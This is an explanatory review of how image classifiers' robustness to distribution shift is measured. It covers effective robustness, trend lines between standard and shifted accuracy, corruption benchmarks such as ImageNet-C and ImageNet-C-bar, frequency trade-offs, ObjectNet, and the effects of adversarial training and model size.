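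Effective robustness is based on the assumption that standard accuracy predicts shifted accuracy well for ordinary models. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested this on more than 3,000 trained models. Many were trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and others on satellite images, wildlife photographs or ImageNet. The models ranged from modern networks to older methods such as nearest neighbours, which gives a picture the label of the most similar training picture.

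They applied $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, to both accuracies. The table shows how well a straight line fitted the transformed accuracies for some of the shifts.

| Training data | Shifted test set | $R^2$ of the line |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected copy of the test set | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, pictures of the same classes from ImageNet | 0.991 |
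| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | Later years, scored on the worst region | 0.984 |
| CIFAR-10 | Synthetic fog | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | Synthetic brightness change | 0.940 |
| CIFAR-10 | Synthetic Gaussian noise | 0.44 |

On CIFAR-10.2, changing a model's size, training it for longer or giving it more of the same data moved it along the line but not off it. Miller and colleagues conjecture that on shifts such as ImageNetV2, models trained in the ordinary way stay within one percentage point of the accuracy the line predicts.

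On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, eight corruptions, including snow, frost, defocus blur and saturation, had an $R^2$ of at least 0.94, while several others showed no linear trend. For Gaussian noise, a linear fit leaves 56 percent of the variation in transformed accuracy unexplained. Ordinary models scatter so widely around this line that one could appear to have high effective robustness to noise without any special training. For reasons that Miller and colleagues leave open, many corruptions follow a line more closely on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10, which makes the baseline for ImageNet comparisons more reliable.

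Natural shifts can also break the trend. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for detecting breast cancer that has spread, models with 95 percent standard accuracy scored anywhere from about 50 percent, the same as guessing, to 95 percent on images from a new hospital. The $R^2$ was still about 0.4 after averaging ten training runs of each model. Altering the colours during training, to imitate differences in how hospitals stain tissue, raised it to 0.77. The correlation may be weak because the new hospital contributed only ten slides, so many test images are near-copies of each other. When Miller and colleagues built a CIFAR-10 test set from altered copies of a few pictures, the line also fitted poorly.

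### The Gaussian model

To explain when a line appears, Miller and colleagues analyse an artificial task with two classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. Each image is a list of $d$ numbers, drawn from a normal distribution around $\mu$ for one class and $-\mu$ for the other, with the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. A linear classifier multiplies the numbers by weights $\theta$, adds them up and chooses the class by the sign of the result. Its accuracy is

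$$acc = \Phi\left(\frac{\theta^{\top}\mu}{\sigma\,\lVert\theta\rVert}\right)$$

The shift replaces $\mu$ with $\alpha\mu + \beta\Delta$ and $\sigma$ with $\gamma\sigma$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction of length 1. Putting these into the formula and applying $\Phi^{-1}$ gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(acc_{\text{shifted}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(acc) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^{\top}\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

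The first term on the right is a straight line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$, the same for every classifier. The other term depends on how closely the classifier's weights happen to line up with the random direction. In high dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so this term is tiny. Miller and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, its size is at most

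$$\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{d}}$$

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, so $d = 3{,}072$. With $\delta = 0.05$, the square root is 0.049.

The line depends on the noise having the same shape before and after the shift. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an image has only two features. The first has a class mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the second has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A classifier that uses only the first feature and one that uses only the second both have an accuracy of $\Phi(1)$, or 84.1 percent. Now add independent noise with a variance of 0.25 to both features:

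$$\Phi\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 0.25}}\right) = 81.4\% \qquad \Phi\left(\frac{0.1}{\sqrt{0.01 + 0.25}}\right) = 57.8\%$$

The two classifiers had the same standard accuracy, but with the noise added, one lost less than 3 points and the other more than 26. If the noise had been proportional to each feature's variation and had raised both variances by a quarter, both classifiers would have scored 81.4 percent and stayed on one line.

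Miller and colleagues tested this explanation on real images by replacing ordinary Gaussian noise, which is independent in every pixel, with noise whose pattern of variation matches that of CIFAR-10 images. The $R^2$ rose from 0.44 to 0.93. The theory covers only linear classifiers with two classes, but its prediction also held for much more complex models.

The model also suggests why robustness to noise may not carry over to new photographs. In the two-feature example, a training method could get a classifier to rely more on the first feature, which would make it much more robust to noise without improving its standard accuracy. Miller and colleagues find that ridge regularisation, which penalises large weights, does this in their artificial setting. But if new photographs differ from the old ones in a way that does not swamp the second feature, avoiding that feature does not help.

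### Objections to effective robustness

Miller and colleagues point out that mixing a classifier's answers with random guesses lifts it above the line, because the mixture's raw accuracies follow a straight path while the trend line is curved. The invented model from the start of this reference has a standard accuracy of 76 percent and a shifted accuracy of 63.1 percent, exactly on its line. Replacing half its answers with random guesses among 1,000 classes lowers these accuracies to about 38.1 and 31.6 percent. For a standard accuracy of 38.1 percent, the line predicts a shifted accuracy of only 28.1 percent, so the model gains 3.5 points of effective robustness even though its relative robustness is −31.5 points.

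Effective robustness is harder to compare when models learn from different data. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of pictures with captions. The YFCC models had higher effective robustness on ImageNetV2 when standard accuracy was measured on ImageNet, but the ImageNet models did when it was measured on held-out YFCC pictures. A model scores poorly on a standard test that does not match its training data, so the line predicts low accuracy on the shifted set, and the model easily exceeds that prediction.

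Shi and colleagues propose to control for both standard tests at once. If $x$ and $y$ are a model's accuracies on the two tests, the expected shifted accuracy is

$$\text{logit}\,\beta(x, y) = w_x\,\text{logit}(x) + w_y\,\text{logit}(y) + b$$

which replaces the line with a plane. They fitted it to models trained on either dataset and on mixtures of the two. The next table compares ImageNet models with models trained on 15 million captioned web pictures from a collection called LAION. It gives average effective robustness in percentage points.

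| Models and test set | Controlling for ImageNet accuracy only | Controlling for both accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet models, average of four natural shifts | −5.05 | −0.02 |
| LAION models, average of four natural shifts | +5.96 | 0.00 |
| LAION models, ImageNet-R | +9.48 | −0.65 |
| LAION models, ObjectNet | +4.24 | +1.77 |

An 11-point gap between the two groups almost disappears. The plane also predicts much better than the line, and the $R^2$ on ImageNet-R rises from 0.216 to 0.982. Because the plane was fitted to these same models, a test on others is more convincing. For downloaded LAION models not used in the fit, average effective robustness fell from 22.59 to 1.30 points, though it was still 7.49 points on ImageNet-R.

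Despite this result, the LAION models may still be better at labelling sketches and other renditions. If LAION contains many such pictures, accuracy on its held-out pictures already reflects skill with them, so controlling for that accuracy removes the advantage from the score even though the models still have it. Shi and colleagues caution that the natural test sets may no longer be a real shift for models trained on so much web data. Their method requires knowing what a model was trained on, which rules out models with private training data, and they do not recommend it as a replacement when all the models were trained on the same dataset.

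The same problem affects the correlation of 0.24. The networks used to calculate it include 30 trained on extra data, all scored against a line based on ImageNet accuracy. For these networks, effective robustness partly measures how much their training data differed from ImageNet, which need not be related to how they handle noise or blur.

In some cases, standard and shifted accuracy are inversely correlated. Shi and colleagues cite work by Teney and colleagues (2022) as an example. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show that noisy training data can cause this when combined with nuisance features, which are parts of the input irrelevant to the correct label. They also prove a lower bound on a linear classifier's error under shift in these conditions. When the correlation is negative, choosing the model with the highest standard accuracy tends to yield one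 that performs poorly on the shifted images.

The trend is therefore worth checking before use. Shi and colleagues suggest applying their method only where the fit is good enough. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) offers a check that needs no labels for the shifted images. It measures how often two networks agree with each other, separately on the standard images and on the shifted ones. If the two agreement rates follow a line across pairs of networks, the accuracies usually do too.

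### Selection bias in ImageNetV2

Another problem with ImageNetV2 affects the size of the accuracy drop. Recht and colleagues tried to match the new images to the old ones by selection frequency, the share of workers who agreed that an image showed its class. With only about ten workers per image, that share is a noisy estimate, and matching on it can leave the new images harder than the old ones.

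For example, suppose 90 percent of all possible workers would select an easy picture and 60 percent a hard one. The chance that exactly eight out of ten workers select it is then 19 percent for an easy picture and 12 percent for a hard one. ImageNet has already been filtered, so suppose half its pictures are hard, compared with three quarters of the new candidates from Flickr. Among pictures that eight of ten workers selected, 38 percent are hard in ImageNet and 65 percent in the new set. The new group is therefore harder, even though workers selected the pictures in both groups at the same rate.

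Engstrom and colleagues (2020) estimate that correcting for this bias reduces a drop of nearly 12 points to about 3.6. An effective robustness of 1.5 points, typical of the Instagram networks, closes 13 percent of a 12-point gap but about 40 percent of a 3.6-point gap. The correction therefore weakens the claim that even these networks are far from closing the gap.

The correlations are less sensitive to bias, since a bias of the same size for every model leaves them unchanged. A bias that lowered weak models' scores more than strong models' would matter more, because it would also change the slope of the line.

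### Which measure for which question

Someone choosing a model to deploy should compare raw accuracy on images like those it will encounter, because it doesn't matter to the user whether a correct label comes from general skill or from some special robustness. Where such images are unavailable and the trend holds, Miller and colleagues advise choosing the model with the best standard accuracy. A corruption score is worth adding only if it improves on that choice. Among the five invented models, standard accuracy predicts natural accuracy slightly better than corruption accuracy does, with a correlation of 0.99 rather than 0.98, and it requires no extra testing. The strong 2025 result for segmentation models in real bad weather is relevant to choosing a model, but not to whether training against corruptions helps in real fog.

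The accuracy drop is useful for planning because it estimates how far a deployed model will fall short of its laboratory result. Laugros and colleagues chose it because industry generally measures robustness this way. The drop can rank models by robustness only when their standard accuracies are nearly equal, and then it gives almost the same ranking as effective robustness.

Effective robustness, read together with relative robustness, is the right measure for judging a training method, because it compares the resulting model with ordinary models of the same standard accuracy trained on the same data. Suppose the invented model at 65 percent had been trained with a new method. It is 2 points above expectation on the natural shift and 1 point below on corruptions, so a researcher who screened methods by corruption robustness would have rejected the most promising of the five. Miller and colleagues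 recommend that papers report both accuracies and plot a new method against existing models, so that readers can see how well the baseline fits before they trust a distance from it.

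## Why a corruption benchmark can mislead

Effective robustness corrects for standard accuracy, but a corruption score can still mislead. A network may score well because its training images resembled the test corruptions, or because it learned to ignore fine detail that noise destroys but that it needs to classify other images. Image filters also cannot produce some of the changes that reduce classifiers' accuracy the most.

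### Training pictures that resemble the test corruptions

AugMix leaves out every operation that overlaps with ImageNet-C, so that the benchmark measures robustness to unseen corruptions. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) argue in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that this precaution is not enough. They trained several CIFAR-10 networks, each on images altered by one kind of operation, with the altered copies overlaid as in AugMix, and tested them on motion blur, which none of them had seen. Networks trained with geometric operations such as sideways shifts did much better than one trained on clean images, while those trained with colour changes did no better. This is probably because several shifted copies of an image, when overlaid, look like a blurred image.

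To measure such resemblance, Mintun and colleagues needed a distance between image changes. They take a network trained in the ordinary way and use the numbers in its last hidden layer, just before it chooses a class, as a description $\hat f(x)$ of each picture $x$. An image change $t$ then has the features

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\big]$$

which is the average shift in the description when they apply $t$ to a sample of pictures. Two changes are close if they shift the description in a similar direction and by a similar amount, even if they alter different pixels.

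An augmentation method produces many different changes, so there are several ways to define its distance from a corruption. Comparing the method's average change with the corruption's average works badly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that impulse noise and motion blur are 5 units apart, and a network trains on impulse noise 10 percent of the time and motion blur the rest. The average training change is then 4.5 units from impulse noise, which looks far away even though the network trained on plenty of it. When Mintun and colleagues trained networks on such mixtures, the error on impulse noise stayed low until the share of noise in training was almost zero.

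They therefore use the Minimal Sample Distance, which depends only on the closest training change. For a large sample $\mathbb{A}$ of the changes that a method produces, and a corruption whose random versions $c$ follow the distribution $p_c$, it is

$$d_{\text{MSD}} = \min_{a \in \mathbb{A}} \big\lVert f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_c}[f(c)] \big\rVert$$

In the invented mixture this distance is close to zero, in line with the low error.

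To test whether the distance predicts error, they trained a network with each of the 512 combinations of nine basic operations, five geometric and four of colour. They measured each combination's distance to each of the 15 corruptions, using 100,000 sampled changes, and compared it with the network's error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings instead of exact values, was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. It reached 0.90 for impulse noise and 0.86 for motion blur, but was only 0.35 for pixelation, 0.33 for JPEG compression and 0.27 for brightness. Using a different network to calculate the features gave similar results.

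### ImageNet-C-bar

If augmentations help on ImageNet-C partly because they resemble its corruptions, they should help less on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues built ImageNet-C-bar to test this. They wrote 30 new corruptions, including warps, colour distortions and added patterns, and sampled 100,000 possible sets of ten whose average error for an ordinary network was within one percentage point of ImageNet-C's. For the new benchmark, they chose the ten corruptions that contributed most to a set's distance from ImageNet-C, including a checkerboard, concentric sine waves, sparkles and a refraction effect. They fixed this procedure before looking at how any augmentation method performed.

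The table gives their results for ResNet-50s, with errors in percent and gains in percentage points. Among the methods, AutoAugment searches for the combination of operations that gives the best accuracy on clean images, Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of an image, and ANT trains on noise that a second network learns to make as harmful as possible.

| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C-bar | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar |
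|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 58.1 | 57.7 | n/a | n/a |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Style transfer | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ANT | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every method gains less on the new corruptions, but the size of the loss varies greatly. Patch Gaussian and AugMix are practically tied on ImageNet-C. On ImageNet-C-bar, AugMix keeps about 60 percent of its gain and Patch Gaussian about 13 percent, which leaves Patch Gaussian behind AutoAugment, a method it had beaten by almost six points. (The last three rows and ANT's gains in particular need some caution, because ANT and the two DeepAugment networks came from other laboratories with different training settings.)

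ImageNet-C-bar is not simply a harder test than ImageNet-C. Ordinary training gives almost the same error on both. Five stronger networks that do not rely mainly on augmentation also show no consistent increase in error on ImageNet-C-bar, with changes ranging from −3.4 to +1.1 points.

The smaller gains in that comparison could also be due to how the methods were selected. Researchers developed and published several of them because they did well on ImageNet-C, and methods selected on one test tend to do worse on the next. Style transfer also lost most of its gain, even though repainted pictures don't look like any of the corruptions. The experiment with 512 combinations is better evidence that resemblance matters, because nobody had selected those combinations for their benchmark scores.

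Mintun and colleagues also offer the best counterargument to their own warning. Networks generalise among changes that look alike, so one simple operation can protect against many complicated corruptions. Adding operations that do not resemble a given corruption also does little harm. They sampled 100,000 AugMix changes for CIFAR-10 and sorted them by distance to the test corruptions. Training on about 100 of the closest ones beat ordinary AugMix by only about 1 percent, although ordinary AugMix rarely produces such close matches. Training on the most distant ones lowered accuracy by about 5 percent. A method with widely varied operations can therefore cover many corruptions at once, and the broadest methods in the table keep a real advantage on ImageNet-C-bar.

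One recommendation is to split image changes the way machine learning splits data, with separate changes for training, development and the final test. ImageNet-C comes with four corruptions for development, but they are poorly suited to it because they look too much like the 15 in the test.

They also suggest that Taori and colleagues and Hendrycks and colleagues may have reached different conclusions because corruption robustness transfers to natural shifts that look like the corruptions but not to others. They did not test this on natural images, which would be harder than comparing two filters because a rendition, such as a photograph of a plush lobster, has no unaltered original. One could compare the average features of renditions with those of ordinary photographs of the same classes, but the difference would reflect backgrounds and poses as well as texture.

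### Corruptions that predict without causing

Among single corruptions, robustness to brightness changes best predicts robustness on ImageNetV2. Tolerating brightness changes may help a network with new photographs, or something else, such as more varied training data, may improve both. Taori and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on individual corruptions, which makes it possible to tell these explanations apart. The table shows results for some of these networks, with the first two columns of figures in percent and the last in percentage points.

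| Corruption used in training | Standard accuracy | Average accuracy on corruptions | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1 | 42.1 | −0.36 |
| Brightness | 75.3 | 43.9 | −0.28 |
| Colour saturation | 74.9 | 42.4 | −0.27 |
| Gaussian noise | 73.0 | 45.6 | +0.21 |
| Fog | 71.8 | 37.9 | −0.83 |
| Pixelation | 68.5 | 39.6 | +1.17 |
| Motion blur | 67.5 | 38.7 | +1.49 |
| Defocus blur | 31.9 | 18.2 | +1.30 |

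Training on brightness changes raised effective robustness by 0.08 points, far less than plain ResNet-50s differ from one training run to another. Training on saturation changes, the second-best predictor, did no better. It made the network far more robust to saturation changes but hardly any steadier on video.

The network trained on motion blur lost almost nine points of standard accuracy, although it seems to be a success by effective robustness alone. Adding its effective robustness to the accuracy predicted by Recht and colleagues' line gives an estimated accuracy of about 56 percent on ImageNetV2, compared with 64 percent for the baseline. By the same method, every network that Taori and colleagues trained on corruptions is estimated to do worse than the baseline on ImageNetV2.

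Five of these networks have a standard accuracy below 70 percent, and all five have positive effective robustness, from 0.49 to 1.49 points. The nine above 70 percent range from −0.83 to +0.29. A network can rise above the trend line just by becoming less accurate, as happens when random guesses replace some of its answers, and something similar may be happening here. The network trained on defocus blur has an effective robustness of 1.30 points, but that is no reason to use it, because it classifies fewer than a third of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly.

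Training on synthetic corruptions can improve robustness to some natural shifts. A ResNet-50 trained on a mixture of Gaussian noise, contrast changes, motion blur and JPEG compression gained 5.0 points of relative robustness and 4.8 points of effective robustness on the anchor frames of YTBB-Robust. On ImageNetV2, its effective robustness is only 0.05. The benefit on video frames is still unexplained, though compressed video and JPEG files share some artifacts.

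A predictor can also be useful without being a cause. A laboratory that is only choosing among finished models could use brightness robustness to predict robustness on ImageNetV2, provided its models resemble those behind the correlation. The prediction becomes unreliable when researchers start training models to improve the score. For example, a laboratory that judged the saturation network by saturation alone would expect an unusually robust model and get an ordinary one.

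### Coarse and fine detail

Training on one corruption can also make a network worse at others. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Lopes and colleagues, 2019) explains this by the spatial frequencies each corruption affects. A Fourier transform splits a picture into waves of different widths. Wide waves, or low frequencies, form broad areas of light and dark, while narrow waves, or high frequencies, form edges and fine texture.

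Yin and colleagues tested networks by adding one wave at a time to the pictures:

$$x' = x + v\,U_{i,j}$$

Here $U_{i,j}$ is a wave with a particular frequency in each direction, and $v$ sets its strength. The error rate for each wave shows how sensitive a network is to that frequency. A network with standard training was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Training with Gaussian noise or against adversarial attacks made networks much more robust at high frequencies but less robust at the lowest ones.

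This matches Yin and colleagues' report that Gaussian noise training and adversarial training helped with all the noises and many of the blurs, but hurt under fog and contrast changes. Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, so pixel noise mainly obscures fine detail, and blur removes it. A network that relies less on fine detail does better on both. Fog and reduced contrast mainly alter the broad areas of light and dark, which such a network has come to depend on.

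The Gaussian model from the discussion of trend lines can illustrate the trade-off. Suppose a picture has one coarse feature and one fine feature, each with a class mean of 1 or −1 and a variance of 1. Pixel noise raises the variance of the fine feature to 4, and fog raises that of the coarse feature to 4. A classifier with weights $w_c$ and $w_f$ then has an accuracy of

$$\Phi\left(\frac{w_c + w_f}{\sqrt{w_c^2\sigma_c^2 + w_f^2\sigma_f^2}}\right)$$

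Weighting the coarse and fine features equally works best for clean pictures, but for noisy pictures it is best to give the coarse feature four times the weight of the fine one. The table shows the resulting accuracies in percent.

| Invented classifier | Clean | Pixel noise | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best weights for clean pictures | 92.1 | 81.4 | 81.4 |
| Best weights for noisy pictures | 88.7 | 86.8 | 73.2 |

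Adapting to noise raises accuracy by about 5 points under noise but lowers it by about 8 under fog. It also reduces accuracy on clean pictures, as Gaussian noise training did for the ResNet-50.

This trade-off helps to explain the negative correlations of fog and contrast with the strict video test, on which adversarially trained networks do well.

Frequency is only part of the explanation, because the trade-off does not work equally well in reverse. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) reports that Yin and colleagues randomly disturbed low frequencies during training to improve robustness there, but this did not help and made networks worse under fog. Natural images carry most of their information at low frequencies, so random changes there damage the image. Real fog also follows a smooth, regular pattern that such disturbances do not imitate.

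Some augmentations avoid the trade-off between robustness to noise and robustness to fog. *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022) notes that a varied set of operations covering low, middle and high frequencies improves overall robustness, and that AugMix is especially effective. This agrees with the results on ImageNet-C-bar, where the broad methods kept more of their gains than Patch Gaussian did. The frequency argument is therefore a stronger objection to training on noise than to augmentation in general.

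### Changes that a filter cannot make

A synthetic corruption alters an existing photograph but keeps its subject, viewpoint and setting. It can stretch or blur a chair, but it cannot show the chair from below or put it in a bathroom. ObjectNet was designed to vary viewpoint and setting, and Borji's reanalysis shows roughly how much this reduces accuracy.

On the 18,574 images whose classes also occur in ImageNet, cropping to the labelled object recovered about a fifth to two fifths of the published drop, leaving a drop of 25 to 35 points. Borji's own code gave larger gains, partly because it started from lower accuracy on the full images. Even after adding the most favourable figure, 30 points, to the published results, he estimates that a gap of at least 15 points remains.

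The effect of cropping varies between classes. Accuracy on bananas rose from 27 to 70 percent. Safety pins were the easiest class for almost all the networks with or without cropping, and Borji noticed that most of the safety pin pictures show a single pin in someone's hand, at about the same distance from the camera.

Cropping to a box removes other objects and most of the background, but it also makes the object larger in the network's input, so background alone may not account for the gain. Borji ran a smaller experiment on ten classes from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, training and testing on the same kind of picture each time. A ResNet-18 reached 66.9 percent accuracy on full scenes, 78 percent on boxes and 80.3 percent on objects cut out from their background. Surroundings therefore seem to reduce accuracy even when a network has trained on cluttered scenes, though with 300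 test pictures each figure has a margin of error of about five points.

Cropped ObjectNet images still include unusual viewpoints, rotated objects, hands that cover part of an object and objects that look unlike others of their class. Borji also found problems with the test, including wrong labels, objects he could identify only by reading the text on them, and easily confused classes such as bath towels and bed sheets. The ObjectNet paper reports that people reach about 95 percent, but they named the objects present in a scene, which is easier than giving the one intended label. Viewpoint therefore may not account for the whole remaining gap. But noise, blur and compression don't change most of the possible causes, which is a good reason to expect the near-zero correlation between corruption robustness and performance on ObjectNet.

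Borji also applied 14 of ImageNet-C's corruptions to 1,130 ObjectNet images. Three networks were more accurate on images cropped to the object than on full scenes at every severity he tried. He describes this as greater robustness, but the networks were already more accurate on the crops without corruption, so the result does not show that cropping helps them tolerate corruption.

Where a photo was taken matters too, as the French shopfronts showed. Taori and colleagues point out that ImageNet has too little geographical variety. They mention the Inclusive Images dataset, which has more pictures from Africa, Asia and South America, but they did not test models on it. ObjectNet does not fill this gap either because, as Borji notes, it contains only indoor objects that are common, movable and neither fragile nor dangerous.

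Defenders of corruption benchmarks can fairly answer that they never meant a blur filter to represent a new viewpoint, and Hendrycks and colleagues recommend using several kinds of test. Synthetic images can also come from software that renders three-dimensional models. Dünkel and colleagues point out that such software can control the scene precisely, but needs a model for every class and struggles with shifts such as snow. Their own image generator handles snow but deliberately keeps each object's form and position, so it does not test viewpoint either.

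### What an average hides

ImageNet-C combines 75 test conditions into one number, so large losses on some corruptions can go unnoticed. Suppose a method gains 10 points on the three noises, the four blurs and pixelation, loses 8 points on fog and contrast, and changes nothing else. Its average over the 15 corruptions rises by about 4 points. A laboratory that used this average to choose a network for a camera on foggy roads would pick the one that performs worse in fog.

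The average also depends on which corruptions the benchmark includes. Mintun and colleagues recalculated their results without two of ImageNet-C-bar's ten corruptions, checkerboard and blue noise. AutoAugment's error was then 57.3 percent and Patch Gaussian's 57.2, against 57.4 for ordinary training, so both gains had practically vanished. AugMix was still about 3 points better than ordinary training. The strongest method, DeepAugment with AugMix, also varied widely across corruptions, cutting the error by 31 points on single-frequency noise and by about 2 on inverse sparkles.

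Averaging over severities also hides how accuracy changes as a corruption gets stronger. For example, one network might score 75, 70, 60, 40 and 15 percent at five increasing levels of noise, while another scores 62, 58, 53, 47 and 40. Both average 52 percent, but the first is better for a camera that adds slight noise, and the second for one that often adds a lot.

Real classifiers changed rank in this way under the painting styles in CNS-Bench. The standard vision transformer did best under a mild painting style, but it was the least robust of five similarly sized network designs when Dünkel and colleagues averaged over all shifts and strengths. Its relative corruption error was 0.93, compared with 0.57 for the best design. The ranking under the cartoon style stayed the same at every strength, so testing at one strength would have been enough to establish it.

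Dünkel and colleagues also record each picture's failure point, the lowest strength at which a network misclassifies it. Failures build up gradually under snow, but many occur close to a strength of 1.5 under the cartoon style, perhaps because networks start to label pictures "comic book", which is an ImageNet class. Average accuracy cannot distinguish a gradual decline from a sudden one, and the difference matters to anyone deciding when a system should stop relying on its camera.

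The CNS-Bench results come from more recent networks than most of the evidence on corruptions, and they confirm that the choice of severity still matters. They don't show whether today's training recipes score well on corruptions because their augmentations resemble the test corruptions, since CNS-Bench compares designs, sizes and kinds of pretraining rather than individual augmentations. Testing networks trained with current recipes on both ImageNet-C and ImageNet-C-bar would address this question directly.

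Averages are still useful because they are less noisy than single results, and Laugros and colleagues found that adding corruptions to a balanced benchmark improved its correlation with natural shifts. Dünkel and colleagues report both an average and the accuracy at each strength, so readers can check whether two networks with the same average fail under the same conditions.

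## Which training methods help on both kinds of shift

A laboratory that wants to improve a network needs studies that test the same method on both synthetic and natural shifts. Combining DeepAugment with AugMix greatly improves a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, renditions and real blur, but hardly changes its results on ImageNetV2. Several methods that work quite differently show much the same pattern, including the test-time methods that two groups compared in 2026.

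### Adversarial training

Adversarial training searches for the most harmful small change to each training image and teaches the network to classify the image despite it. The network's weights $\theta$ are the solution to

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

where $L$ is the training loss, $\delta$ is the change to the image and $\varepsilon$ limits how far it can alter any pixel. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained with $\varepsilon = 4/255$, or four of the 255 steps between black and white. The table compares it with the plain network. The mCE is a ratio to AlexNet's errors, and the other figures are error rates in percent.

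| Test | Plain ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 23.9 | 46.2 |
| ImageNet-C (mCE) | 76.7 | 94.0 |
| ImageNet-R | 63.9 | 68.6 |
| Real Blurry Images | 58.7 | 71.6 |

Adversarial training made this network worse on all four tests. It helped with only two of ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions, frosted glass and pixelation. The network made more errors than AlexNet under fog, brightness and contrast changes. This fits the trade-off between coarse and fine detail that Yin and colleagues described.

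However, this network is the most robust ResNet-50 in the study when robustness is measured by accuracy drop. Its accuracy falls 43.5 points between ordinary photographs and renditions, compared with 56.0 for the plain network and 45.2 for the one trained with DeepAugment and AugMix. Its drop is smaller than the plain network's because its error on ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes is higher, at 25.1 percent compared with 7.9 percent.

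On video, too, adversarial training looks better when measured by effective robustness than by relative robustness. In the strict test on neighbouring frames, Taori and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks scored an average of 6.7 points above the trend line for standard models on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 points above it on YTBB-Robust. But the ResNet-50s among them had an average relative robustness of −8.5 and −0.7 points, respectively.

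The loss of standard accuracy accounts for the difference. If the original network $f$ lies on the line, the relative robustness of the altered network $f'$ is

$$\tau(f') = \rho(f') - \big[\beta(acc_1(f)) - \beta(acc_1(f'))\big]$$

The bracketed term is the accuracy that the altered network would be expected to lose under the shift just because it is less accurate on the anchor frames. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust this loss is about 15 points, and the extra steadiness offsets 6.7 of them. This calculation is approximate, since the two averages may cover slightly different groups of networks. On YTBB-Robust the expected loss is under 6 points, and the extra steadiness offsets nearly all of it.

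More recent work has not overturned this. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, a 2025 survey, still warns that adversarial training can reduce robustness on some natural test sets. This is weak confirmation, because the survey relies on an earlier study for the claim and adds no measurements of its own.

Some forms of adversarial training help with renditions. AdvProp trains on ordinary and adversarial images together but normalises the two kinds separately, so that the adversarial images do not distort how the network processes ordinary ones. An AdvProp network classified 57.8 percent of ImageNet-R correctly, the best result Taori and colleagues found without extra training data, compared with 52.1 percent for the ResNeXt-101 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix.

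However, the ResNeXt is 11.2 points above the standard line, compared with 7.5 for the AdvProp network, so the AdvProp network's lead on renditions comes from its higher standard accuracy. AdvProp showed little sign of a benefit on ImageNetV2.

The adversarially trained network that scored 22.7 points above the ImageNet-R line also has a relative robustness of 5.7 points on that dataset. It has added layers that remove noise from its internal features. The plain adversarially trained ResNet-50 lost 4.7 points on the same images. Whether adversarial training raises or lowers accuracy on renditions therefore depends on the network and the form of training.

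### Larger networks

Hendrycks et al. and Taori et al. seem to disagree about network size. Hendrycks et al. conclude that larger networks improve robustness far more than their gain in standard accuracy would suggest, while Taori et al. find that changing the architecture adds little robustness beyond what the accuracy gain would suggest.

Most of the disagreement comes from the scale used to measure the gains. Replacing a ResNet-50 with a ResNet-152 lowers the error on ordinary photographs of the 200 classes from 7.9 to 6.8 percent and the error on renditions from 63.9 to 58.7 percent. The gain is 5.2 points on renditions and only 1.1 points on photographs, but the smaller network makes so few errors on photographs that 1.1 points is about a seventh of them. The logit scale takes this into account.

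| Change to the ResNet-50 | Change in logit, ordinary photographs | Change in logit, renditions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 instead | +0.16 | +0.22 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | −0.01 | +0.44 |

The larger network improves by similar amounts on both kinds of image, as a network moving along a trend line would. The network trained with augmentation improves only on renditions, so its gain is much better evidence of robustness beyond what higher accuracy would explain.

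Larger models also do better on corruptions. In a separate set of experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues trained ResNets with 50, 152 and 500 layers, and mCE fell from 80.6 to 74.0 to 68.5. On real blur, the ResNet-152 lowered the error by 4.4 points. On DeepFashion Remixed, where clothes are half-hidden or oddly framed, it raised the score from 77.6 to 80.0 on ordinary test images and from 55.1 to 57.1 on the shifted sets, so the gap between the two widened slightly.

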